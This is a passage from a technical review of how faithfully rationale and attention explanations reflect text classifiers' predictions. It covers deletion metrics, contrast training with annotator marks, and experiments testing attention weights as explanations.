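To distinguish redundant text from irrelevant text, Carton and colleagues removed random words from each rationale in steps of 5%, until nothing was left. At each step, they returned the removed words to the contrast document and recalculated both normalised scores. They call the resulting plots fidelity curves and interpret them as follows:

| What the rationale is like | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
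|---|---|---|
| Brief, with little to spare | Worsens quickly | Falls quickly |
| Redundant | Worsens slowly | Falls quickly |
| Padded with irrelevant text | Worsens slowly | Falls slowly |
| Made of parts that depend on each other | Worsens quickly | Falls slowly |

The film review follows the redundant pattern if the rationale is S4 and S5 together. Removing S5 from the rationale hardly affects sufficiency, because S4 alone still gives a probability of 0.94. But it also returns S5 to the contrast document, so comprehensiveness falls from 0.75 to 0.02.

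Rationales for the film reviews, Wikipedia comments and Stanford snippets were mostly redundant in this sense. Those for MultiRC and E-SNLI showed dependence, as one would expect for MultiRC, where answering a question requires several sentences. On FEVER, both scores fell quickly. Carton and colleagues call this a sign of irrelevance, but under their own scheme it would indicate brevity.

These curves come from removing words, which can make a sentence unreadable well before all its evidence is gone. Removing one sentence at a time would be better for studying sentence-level rationales, though a rationale of one or two sentences would give a very short curve.

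### Texts unlike the training data

When a classifier is trained on whole reviews, few or none of its training examples lack a main verdict. If that sentence is deleted, the probability the classifier assigns to the label may fall because the shortened text is unusual, not because the sentence was evidence for the label.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this weakness. They added a component that detects whether an input is a full text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. Full texts still go to the original classifier. The system sets the probability of the label to 1 for a rationale alone and to 0 for a text without its rationale.

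With the added component, the system made the same predictions on real film reviews and produced the same highlights, but the comprehensiveness of highlights based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Random highlights reached 0.65, while the best genuine method without the component scored 0.38. Ordinary classifiers have no such component, but Hsia and colleagues show that the scores can depend almost entirely on how a system handles texts it would never receive in normal use.

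Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that deletion causes the fall in probability for a given classifier. They object that people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its data. A classifier trained only on whole texts has learned nothing from shortened ones, so its output on them depends partly on the random numbers it started with and on technical settings. Two classifiers that learned the same thing from whole reviews could therefore give S4 different scores if they started with different random numbers.

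One way around this problem is to mask the sentence, replacing it with a placeholder instead of cutting it out. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words by measuring how accurate the classifiers remained. Using placeholders and blocking attention to the removed words reduced accuracy least. Cutting the words out reduced it by up to 4.7 percentage points more. But long runs of placeholders are also unfamiliar input for a classifier that wasn't trained on them.

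Another approach is to delete the supposedly important text from all the documents and train a new classifier on what remains. The shortened texts then resemble the training data, but the test no longer measures the original classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that this takes a lot of computation and that the choice of deletions can reveal the correct label. Redundant sentences are also a problem. If every review lost a sentence like S4, the new classifier could learn from sentences like S5 and be just as accurate, even if the original classifier had depended on S4.

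Hase and colleagues instead trained the classifier on partly masked texts from the start. They added a second copy of each training document, with the same label but between 50% and 95% of its words masked at random. This reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average, and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened ones. Comprehensiveness often dropped sharply, for example from 0.52 to 0.36 for LIME's highlights on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues think the original scores were higher because unfamiliar text can more easily push a classifier's confidence to an extreme.

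Madsen and colleagues extend this by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch and leaving the other half unmasked. They also run a statistical test for whether the masked texts are still unfamiliar to the classifier, though passing it doesn't prove that the texts are familiar. After each round of masking, they recalculate which words matter most, because masking one word can make another more important, as deleting S4 does for S5.

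Training on partly masked texts seems the best of these solutions for anyone who can choose how to train the classifier. It doesn't help an auditor who must examine an existing classifier, because a retrained version might rely on different sentences.

### Comparing with random text

For an existing model, one can at least check whether deleting the rationale changes the prediction more than deleting the same amount of random text. DeYoung and colleagues reported scores for random words as a reference point. On MultiRC, for example, words chosen by attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.036, against 0.029 for random words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They keep the 20% of words that a method ranks highest, calculate how much of the prediction remains relative to an empty input, and compare the result with 50 random selections of the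 same size. The method's win rate is the percentage of random selections it beats.

Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven language models on four English datasets. They tried both deleting the unwanted words and replacing them with words from other texts. In 18 of 56 tests that used deletion, the highlighted words did worse than random ones.

The results also depended on how words were removed. For one model on E-SNLI, words chosen by attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For the same model on long film reviews, replacement gave the higher rate, 91.8% against 71.3%. In five of 28 such comparisons for attention, the two methods gave results on opposite sides of the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and trusting them more when they agree. This is sensible, though the methods could agree because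 they share a flaw.

Comparing the effect of deleting marked text with that of deleting random text also helps identify high scores that mean little. In 120 tests on the reasoning steps of large language models, Basu and Chakraborty reached a different conclusion about comprehensiveness than the raw ERASER score would have given in 44% of cases. In nearly all of these, the raw score was favourable but the comparison with random text was not, because removing almost any text damaged the output.

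*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises two further problems with language models: a model may rely on knowledge from its earlier training instead of the text it receives, and unnatural text may make it behave strangely, for example by refusing to answer. If a model labels the claim "Shakira is Colombian" as true with or without the supporting sentence, low comprehensiveness is accurate, since the output did not depend on that sentence. But if the model refuses to answer because the text is garbled, the score reflects the garbling.

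### When human marks score badly

An annotator's marks may score low because the classifier uses other text, in which case the test is working as intended. The annotator's reason can still be a good one. S4 is good evidence that the reviewer disliked the film, even if a classifier relies on the year 1997.

The marks may also be incomplete. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, of which the annotator marked only one. The comprehensiveness of that mark was 0.001, because deleting the marked attack left the other in place. In a FEVER example, the claim is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked a sentence that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997" but not the sentence naming the album, and the sufficiency was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. Researchers can check for missing marks by asking someone to mark all the evidence and then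 repeating the test. In the film review, adding S5 to the marks would raise comprehensiveness from 0.02 to 0.75.

The test may be at fault too. An annotator marked nothing in the Wikipedia comment "makes sense. have a good one.", and that empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 only because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default. Carton and colleagues also blame the test for an E-SNLI example in which a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" in the other. An annotator marked those words as the contradiction, but their sufficiency was 0.002. This looks more like an accurate result about the classifier, which apparently could not detect the contradiction from those words alone, although a person can.

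Explanations that agree well with human marks still need these checks. Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models on E-SNLI, comparing how closely the highlighted words matched the human rationales with how well those words did against random ones. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, so any relationship is likely to be weak.

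## Training a classifier on marked sentences

A classifier trained only on document labels may ignore the text that annotators marked. Researchers have therefore used the marks in training, partly to raise accuracy and partly to get better explanations. Zaidan and colleagues deleted marked phrases from film reviews and trained a classifier to be less confident about the remaining text. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which sentences an annotator would mark and to give those sentences more weight. Both methods made film-review classifiers more accurate, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the marked sentences explain the classifiers' predictions.

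### Learning from contrast documents

A label does not show which of a review's hundreds of words are responsible for it. A learning algorithm can infer this from enough reviews, because "awful" will keep appearing in negative reviews while "Tuesday" appears in both kinds. Zaidan and colleagues intended the marks to let the algorithm learn from fewer reviews.

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM). In its simplest form, an SVM gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a document plus a constant, and chooses the label from the sign of the total. They represented review i as a vector, x_i, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. They set an entry to 1 if the word or mark occurs anywhere in the review and 0 if it doesn't, then scaled each vector to the same length. The classifier's weights form a matching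 vector, w, and the total without the constant is w · x_i.

The label y_i is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The product y_i (w · x_i) is therefore above zero when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. Ordinary SVM training tries to make this product at least 1 for every review. Zaidan and colleagues add a requirement for every marked phrase:

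y_i (w · x_i − w · v_ij) ≥ μ(1 − ξ_ij)

Here v_ij is the contrast document made by deleting phrase j from review i. The margin μ is the amount by which the classifier should be more confident about the full review than about the contrast document. The slack variable ξ_ij is zero if the classifier meets that margin, and it increases as the classifier falls short. Training then minimises this sum:

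½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i + C_contrast Σ ξ_ij

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises reviews that miss the ordinary target of 1, with ξ_i as their slack, and the third penalises contrast documents that miss the margin. The constants C and C_contrast set how heavily each kind of miss is penalised. Zaidan and colleagues chose both constants and μ by testing on reviews kept out of training.

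In the invented film review, the annotator marked S4 ("The film ultimately fails"), and the label is −1. Deleting S4 removes only "ultimately" and "fails" from the list, because its other words and the full stop also occur in other sentences. Suppose the total is −1.2 for the full review and −0.9 for the contrast document, so the left side of the requirement is 0.3. If μ is 0.5, the left side is too small and ξ is 0.4. Training can reduce ξ by making the weights of "ultimately" and "fails" more negative. The classifier does not have to label the contrast document positive, and it should not, because S5 ("I cannot recommend it") is still there.

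This classifier adds up weights, so Zaidan and colleagues can treat the difference between the review and the contrast document as a short document containing only the deleted words. They divide it by μ and add it to the training set with the review's label, which lets them use standard SVM software. In effect, this teaches the classifier that "ultimately fails" is negative on its own.

Contrast training therefore changes the computation behind the label, unlike a separate highlighter that learns to copy annotators. It is similar to training for high comprehensiveness, but uses raw scores instead of probabilities. However, the slack variables allow the classifier to miss the margin on some phrases, and the margin requirement applies only to training reviews. On a new review, the phrases an annotator would mark might not have the most effect. The method also doesn't display any supporting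 sentences.

### How much the marks helped

Zaidan and colleagues trained on up to 1,600 of the reviews that A0 had marked. They tested on another 200 and averaged the accuracy over nine overlapping training sets.

| Training reviews | No marks | Half the reviews marked | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

With 1,600 training reviews, using the marks reduced the classifier's errors by about a third. Marking half the reviews gave most of the benefit, and marking the rest made no statistically significant difference. The results were similar when Zaidan and colleagues kept a random share of the marks in every review, so an annotator who misses many phrases can still be useful.

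Training on 800 reviews, half of them marked, gave slightly better accuracy than training on 1,600 unmarked reviews, though the difference was only one or two of the 200 test reviews. If marking doubles the time spent on a review, as it roughly did for most of the annotators, the 800 reviews would take a quarter less time to annotate.

Zaidan and colleagues trained ordinary SVMs on reviews with the marked phrases removed, and others on only the marked phrases. Both kinds did significantly worse than an SVM trained on complete reviews, and those trained on only the marked phrases did worst. Zaidan and colleagues take the harm from removing the marked phrases as a sign that annotator A0 often marked most of the usable evidence. Removing everything else did even more harm, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation, though a classifier trained on short phrases is also at a disadvantage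 when it is tested on full reviews.

Metzner and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in cancer pathology reports, also compared adding marked passages with adding more reports. They started with 87,252 labelled reports and added 96,679 marked passages to the training set as separate short documents, much as contrast training does. Accuracy rose only from 88.5% to 88.8%. Adding the same number of complete reports instead raised it to 90.3%. A second, more elaborate classifier scored 90.0% with the original reports, 90.4% with the added passages and 90.8% with the added reports. Adding just a few marked passages, for ten common cancer sites, generally lowered overall performance. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if the goal is accuracy.

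The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show when marks are worth collecting. Metzner and colleagues used more than fifty times as many training documents, 69 possible labels instead of two, and a neural network that others had already trained on medical text. They also added the passages as ordinary training documents, without a penalty like C_contrast to limit their influence. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, which covers four language models trained to attend to marked words, reports average gains on only six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the model.

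Zaidan and Eisner found that a model can become less accurate as it learns to predict marks. They assumed that annotators have something like word weights of their own and tend to mark phrases containing influential words, though not reliably. They then fit word weights to both the labels and the marks. Their model of marking could predict that annotators often highlight "great" only if the classifier also gave "great" a large weight.

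In early experiments, the model became better at predicting marks but noticeably worse at classifying reviews. A hundred reviews contain about 74,000 words, each marked or unmarked, but only 100 labels, so the marks dominated training. Zaidan and Eisner solved this by reducing the influence of the marks, typically to between 1/300 and 1/50 of its original size. With 100 training reviews, the revised method raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for each of four annotators, while contrast training raised it by 1 to 3. With 1,600 reviews marked by annotator A0, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

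### Rationales without annotators

Marks made by software can help as much as human marks. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, repeated contrast training on the film reviews with three substitutes for human marks. The first two used OpinionFinder, an existing program that finds words and phrases expressing opinions, and a list of about 8,000 words, most of them labelled positive or negative. With each, they marked a whole sentence if it contained a match and most of its opinion words agreed with the review's label. The third was a random quarter of each review's sentences.

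| Source of the rationales | Overlap with human marks (F1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.56% |
| Human marks | – | 91.61% |
| Human marks widened to sentences | – | 91.33% |
| OpinionFinder | 49.5% | 91.78% |
| Word list | 52.6% | 91.39% |
| Random sentences | 27.3% | 90.00% |
| OpinionFinder and widened human marks | – | 92.50% |

OpinionFinder and the word list did about as well as the annotator, despite overlapping only moderately with the human marks. The gain therefore can't depend much on which passages A0 chose. Much of it probably comes from general knowledge of which words express praise or criticism. A0 had this knowledge, and the word list records it. This knowledge would help less in a task such as judging the methods of a clinical trial, where no comparable list may exist.

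Random sentences gave nearly half the gain of human marks, which is harder to explain. A0 had marked about 29% of them, so some were good rationales by chance. Training on random sentences may also have made the classifier rely less on a few words, since it favors using evidence from throughout a review. Yessenalina and colleagues did not test this explanation.

On reviews of books, DVDs and videos, random sentences raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points, about as much as the other two substitutes. On reviews of kitchen appliances, none of the three made a statistically significant difference. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect that random sentences work well here because product reviews are short and focused. The product reviews averaged six to nine sentences, while the film reviews averaged 31. The researchers also cite estimates that 78% of sentences in product reviews are subjective, compared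 with 25% in film reviews.

Annotators seem to add something, since combining their marks with OpinionFinder's gave significantly better accuracy than using the human marks alone. But a phrase that gives a person a good reason for a judgment can be poor training data for a classifier that handles words one at a time. In one positive review, A0 marked "impossible to hate", which OpinionFinder left out. Readers take the phrase as praise, but contrast training would push the weights of "impossible" and "hate" in the positive direction.

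The same training method can raise accuracy whether the sentences are marked by people, by software or at random. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned an annotator's reasons.

### Weighting sentences by how likely an annotator is to mark them

Zhang and colleagues use a convolutional neural network, which slides pattern detectors called filters along the text. Each filter covers three, four or five words at a time and outputs a number measuring how well they match its pattern. The network keeps each filter's largest output in a sentence. With 20 filters of each length, every sentence becomes a vector of 60 numbers that depends only on the words in that sentence.

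Zhang and colleagues train the network in two stages. In the first, it learns to classify sentences as positive rationales (marked sentences from positive documents), negative rationales (marked sentences from negative documents), or neutral (all other sentences). Using just two classes, rationale and neutral, worked less well. Because nearly all sentences are neutral, Zhang and colleagues discard most of the neutral ones so that the network sees each class equally often.

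In the second stage, the network learns to label whole documents. It adds up the sentence vectors x_j to make a document vector, after multiplying each by a weight a_j:

x_doc = Σ a_j x_j, where a_j = max(p_pos, p_neg)

Here p_pos and p_neg are the estimated probabilities that sentence j is a positive or a negative rationale. A sentence that looks neutral therefore has little weight. A final layer computes a logit for each label from the document vector.

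During the second stage, Zhang and colleagues freeze the part that converts a sentence vector into the three probabilities, but they keep adjusting the filters and word vectors that produce the sentence vector. The probabilities can therefore change, and this stage does not penalize disagreement with the annotators' marks. By the end, a weight of 0.90 may no longer be a good estimate of the chance that an annotator would mark the sentence.

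They tested the network on the film reviews and on four questions that medical reviewers ask about possible bias in clinical trials:

- random sequence generation: whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments truly at random;
- allocation concealment: whether the person assigning patients could know which group they would join;
- blinding of participants and staff: whether they knew who was receiving which treatment;
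- blinding of outcome assessment: whether the people measuring the results knew.

The articles averaged about 300 sentences, and medical reviewers had recorded supporting sentences for some of their answers. Articles averaged only 0.15 to 0.31 supporting sentences, depending on the question, so most had none.

The table gives the percentage of documents each classifier labelled correctly. The attention network learns its sentence weights from the document labels alone, using the method of Yang and colleagues.

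| Classifier | Random sequence generation | Allocation concealment | Blinding of participants and staff | Blinding of outcome assessment | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM using words and word pairs | 74.82 | 73.62 | 75.13 | 67.29 | 86.94 |
| SVM with contrast training | 72.54 | 74.11 | 75.15 | 66.29 | 88.89 |
| Network with equal sentence weights | 72.60 | 72.92 | 74.24 | 63.64 | 87.14 |
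| Network with attention | 74.14 | 73.66 | 74.29 | 63.34 | 86.69 |
| Network with weights learned from marks | 77.42 | 76.14 | 76.47 | 69.67 | 90.43 |

Learning the weights from marks beat learning them from labels on every task, by between 2.2 and 6.3 points. Contrast training helped much less with the medical articles than with the film reviews. On two of the four medical questions, it was less accurate than an SVM that used word pairs and no marks. Another SVM, designed for these medical questions, also learned from marked sentences and answered all four questions together. It came within 0.14 points of the network on blinding of participants and staff, but was at least a point behind on the other three.

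These results are good evidence that marked sentences can improve a neural classifier, but they don't show that the sentence weights are responsible. The network also begins its second stage with filters already trained to recognise rationales, an advantage the attention network lacks. Those filters might have improved accuracy even with equal weights. A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping the filters from the first stage and giving every sentence the same weight in the second.

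### Whether the top-weighted sentences matter most

The network's equations show why its top-weighted sentences need not be the ones it relied on most, despite the claim of Zhang and colleagues about its construction. Let W_k be the list of numbers that the final layer uses to compute the logit for label k. The logit is

z_k = W_k · x_doc = W_k · Σ a_j x_j = Σ a_j (W_k · x_j) = Σ a_j s_jk

where s_jk = W_k · x_j is the sentence's own score for label k, the logit it would give by itself with a weight of 1. Each sentence therefore adds its weight times its score, a_j s_jk.

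Suppose an article has 300 sentences. One has a weight of 0.90 and a score of 0.5 for the predicted label, so it adds 0.45 to the logit. The other 299 each have a weight of 0.02 and a score of 0.1, so they add 0.002 each and 0.598 together. The top sentence has 45 times the weight of any other but supplies 43% of the total of 1.048.

If the logit for the other label is zero, the network gives its prediction a probability of 0.74. Deleting the top sentence lowers this to 0.65, and deleting the other 299 sentences instead lowers it to 0.61. A screen showing only the top sentence would leave out more than half of the support for the predicted label.

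Small weights could easily add up in this way in the medical articles. Fewer than two in a thousand of their sentences were marked as rationales, but balancing raised the share to two-thirds in the first stage of training. A classifier trained on such a sample tends to overestimate how common rationales are, so ordinary sentences probably have higher weights than they should.

In this example, the top sentence still contributes more than any other single sentence. That is not always the case. In the first film-review example, S5 contributed more than S4 despite its smaller weight.

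A heavily weighted sentence can also count against the predicted label, because a_j is the larger of p_pos and p_neg. If a glowing review contains one harsh sentence, p_neg for that sentence may be 0.95, which gives it a very large weight. The sentence will then probably lower the logit for "positive" or raise the one for "negative". To display rationales, Zhang and colleagues rank sentences by the larger of the two probabilities, whatever the predicted label, so the harsh sentence could appear at the top as the explanation for a positive label. Ranking by p_pos alone when the prediction is positive would avoid this mistake, but it would still not use the scores.

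The same equation also gives a better ranking. With two labels, the contribution of sentence j to a positive prediction is

a_j (s_j,pos − s_j,neg)

A sentence's contribution is exactly how much the difference between the logits would shrink if someone deleted the sentence. Deleting one sentence leaves every other term unchanged, because each sentence vector depends only on its own sentence and the weights do not have to add up to one, as they do in a network with softmax attention. Anyone using Zhang and colleagues' network could therefore display exact contributions with a few multiplications per sentence.

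Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, derive the same kind of sum for attention over words, with each word's attention weight multiplied by its polarity score. Their analysis suggests that training will usually give large attention weights to words with strong polarity in a simple classifier whose words each tend to appear in positive documents, in negative ones or equally in both. This depends on a scaling constant in the attention formula. If its value is unsuitable, training may favour positive words over negative ones or the reverse, even though both are informative.

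Something similar may happen in film reviews, where a sentence calling the film "awful" should have both a high p_neg and a strong score for "negative", so Zhang and colleagues' claim may be roughly right for many reviews. But their sentence weights come from annotators' marks, so the claim depends on whether the same sentences also strongly affect the final layer's output.

Recent studies of much larger models confirm that attention weights alone can mislead. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a large attention weight on a very small vector adds little to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply a word's attention weight by the relative size of its vector and by how closely the vector's direction matches that of the layer's output. They compared this full product with three other measures, including raw attention weights, by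 removing the words that each measure ranked highest or lowest in four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The full product was best at identifying the important words, and raw attention weights were worst.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure a word's contribution to the output of one layer, which later layers transform in complicated ways. Zhang and colleagues' network computes the logits from the document vector with a single multiplication, so the contribution to the prediction can be calculated exactly.

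Zhang and colleagues support their claims about explanation with four example sentences. One, from a trial that the network correctly judged to be at low risk of bias, reads "The study was performed double blind". Another, from an unfavourable review of *The English Patient*, mentions "the only redeeming qualities about this film" before praising the acting and the desert scenery. A person can see why that sentence suggests an unfavourable review, but most of its words are complimentary, and its weight doesn't show whether the network counted it for or against the film. All four examples are plausible, but four chosen sentences can't show how often the network's selections are plausible. Zhang and colleagues also did not delete any of the four to see whether the prediction changed.

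### Which sentences people prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested the displayed sentences on people. They used 1,800 film reviews to train the attention network and the network that learns from marks. On the remaining 200 reviews, the best attention network from several runs was 88.5% accurate, and the best network that learned from marks was 90.0% accurate.

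Strout and colleagues then took the 166 reviews that both networks had labelled correctly and showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, two copies of each review along with its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that a different network had weighted most heavily. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or said that the two were equal. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed a control question, and kept collecting them until at least two reliable workers agreed.

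| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from marks v. attention | 43.47% | 20.48% | 36.14% |
| Attention v. three random sentences | 57.23% | 15.66% | 27.12% |

When the workers had a preference, they chose the network trained on marks about twice as often as the attention network. For one positive review, the top sentence from the network trained on marks was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the attention network's top sentence described part of the plot, the restrictions of New York society. The two networks had the same top sentence in only 18.6% of reviews, and their top three sentences had no overlap in a third of reviews. The attention network still did much better than chance, so it had learned something about which sentences people find supportive from the document labels alone.

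The workers' preference measures plausibility directly and, unlike overlap with human marks, doesn't penalise good sentences that the original annotator left unmarked. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because the workers saw only the text, the label and the highlights.

The task also favours the network trained on marks. A0 had looked for passages that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, and the workers were looking for nearly the same thing, sentences that supported the label. The result shows that the network learned to pick out sentences in new reviews much as A0 would, which is useful if readers need a quick justification for a label they have reason to trust.

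Training on more documents may also make highlights more plausible. Metzner and colleagues measured how many of the words that specialists had marked were among those with the highest attention weights. Adding marked passages to the training reports increased this overlap, but for one of the classifier's two attention mechanisms, adding extra complete reports increased it about as much.

Strout and colleagues also examined the reviews that both networks misclassified. The network trained on marks tended to highlight sentences supporting its wrong label, whereas the attention network highlighted more sentences supporting the correct one. The researchers call the analysis too small to be conclusive, and their accuracy figures imply that it covered only nine reviews. They ask whether an explanation serves people better by giving the best available support for a decision or by casting doubt on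 it.

Highlights that contradict the label could alert a reader to a mistake, but they would be an odd explanation of how the network made it. Perhaps the attention network gave those sentences large weights but low scores, and lower-ranked sentences contributed more to the label. Both networks add up weighted sentence vectors, so multiplying each sentence's weight by its score would show whether this had happened.

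## Do the sentences a classifier attends to drive its prediction?

The attention network that Strout and colleagues tested learned its sentence weights from document labels alone. Developers often display the most heavily weighted sentences of such a network as the reasons for its prediction. Yang and colleagues, who designed this kind of network, suggested this use, writing that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to a decision. Later experiments support the weaker claim that the sentence with the largest weight usually matters more than a random one. Removing that sentence seldom changes the label.

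### How the network weights sentences

Yang and colleagues call their design a hierarchical attention network because it combines words into sentences and then sentences into a document. It first turns each word into a vector. A recurrent layer then goes through the sentence one word at a time, once from each end, updating a running summary as it goes. The layer joins the two summaries at each word, which gives that word a new vector containing information about the rest of the sentence. The network then weights these new vectors and adds them up to make a sentence vector.

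A second recurrent layer does the same with the sentence vectors. It passes through the document in both directions and produces a new vector, h_i, for each sentence i. Three equations then give the document vector, v:

u_i = tanh(W h_i + b)

α_i = exp(u_i · q) / Σ_j exp(u_j · q)

v = Σ α_i h_i

The first equation transforms each sentence's vector, using tanh to keep every number between −1 and 1. The other two are the softmax and the weighted sum described earlier, where q is the learned query vector and the α_i are the attention weights. A final layer computes a logit for each label from v.

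The network computes only one set of sentence weights per document, before it computes any logits, so a large weight doesn't show which label a sentence supports.

Attention modestly improves accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared their network with a version that gives equal weight to every word in a sentence and every sentence in a document. On six collections of reviews and questions, attention raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

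### What a sentence's vector contains

According to Yang and colleagues, h_i summarises the sentences around sentence i while still focusing on sentence i. The weight α_i therefore scales this whole mixture, not just the text of sentence i.

The invented film review shows how much this can matter. Suppose the text of its five sentences has the scores used earlier (0, −2, −2, 1 and 6), where a positive score favours the label "negative". Suppose also that the second recurrent layer gives each sentence a vector that is half its own and half the next sentence's, except for the last sentence, which keeps its own vector. Real recurrent layers mix sentences in more complicated ways.

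| Sentence | Attention weight | Score of its vector | Weight × score | Contribution of its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| S2 | 0.10 | −2.0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| S3 | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| S4 | 0.60 | 3.5 | 2.10 | 0.35 |
| S5 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 2.40 |

The last two columns each add up to 2.35, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.91. S4 ("The film ultimately fails") has by far the largest weight, and its vector makes the largest contribution, 2.10. But 1.80 of that comes from the text of S5 ("I cannot recommend it"). In Zhang and colleagues' network, multiplying weight by score gives a sentence's exact contribution, because each vector depends on only one sentence. Here the same calculation attributes evidence from S5 to S4.

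One sentence can also change the weight of another. In the scallops review, Yang and colleagues say that the network uses the surrounding text to identify the review as positive and ignores "I don't even like scallops". This is useful for classification, but it means that a sentence may get almost no weight because of the sentences around it.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They acknowledge in a footnote that the paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Wallace co-wrote, had presented attention as a way to interpret a model. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

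Their main classifier passes words through a recurrent layer and then applies attention to the words, with no separate level for sentences. They compared its attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a single word changes the output. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

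The table gives the average tau on five of their classification datasets, with both values where the two labels differ. The last column is for a simpler classifier in which each word's vector depends only on that word.

| Dataset | Attention v. gradients | Attention v. leave-one-out | Attention v. gradients, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Stanford film snippets | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69 |
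| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hospital notes: diabetes or not | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes: acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank just over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Agreement was much higher without the recurrent layer. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the layer mixes context.

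"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth for which words matter, and that many unimportant words in arbitrary order could lower Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement between rankings. But those words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

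For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. This often changed the output little, even when one word had started with a very large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69.

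In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", while the alternative weights emphasised "was". With either set, the classifier gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be the main reason for the output.

The exception was recognising diabetes in hospital notes. When the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, moving the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the disease and the rest of the note cannot replace them.

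The 0.01 limit allows larger changes in the logit when a prediction is confident. For example, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6, which could rise to about −3.9 without exceeding the limit. The alternative weights could therefore remove a good deal of the evidence for a negative label without counting as a change. Such alternatives are also easier to find because each word's vector includes information from its context, and shifting weight between two words has little effect if their vectors contain the same evidence. The experiment shows that many heatmaps are compatible with the same output, but not which words influenced it.

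### Removing the most heavily weighted sentences

The most direct evidence about sentences comes from Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They trained hierarchical attention networks to predict the topics of questions on Yahoo Answers and the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. They also trained "flat" networks that apply attention to all the words of a document at once. They altered only the last attention layer of each network, which weights sentences in the hierarchical networks.

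Serrano and Smith removed a sentence by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to one, then ran the final layer again. They rescaled the weights because the document vector might otherwise be smaller than any the final layer had received in training. They then compared removing the most heavily weighted sentence with removing another sentence at random.

Removing the top sentence nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more than removing the other sentence. When it didn't, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent layers, removing the top sentence changed the predicted label for only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset.

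Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy partly explains this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to reveal the topic. They were still surprised, because these networks typically weight ten or fewer sentences.

They next removed several items, in descending order of weight, until the predicted label changed. If the weights identify which items matter most to the prediction, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by gradient multiplied by attention weight. The gradient measures how strongly the predicted label's probability responds to a small change in an item's weight.

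The final layer is linear, so the gradient has a simple form. Let s_ik be the score that sentence i's vector would give label k by itself, and let p_k be the predicted probability of label k. If k is the predicted label, then

∂p_k / ∂α_i = p_k (s_ik − Σ_m p_m s_im)

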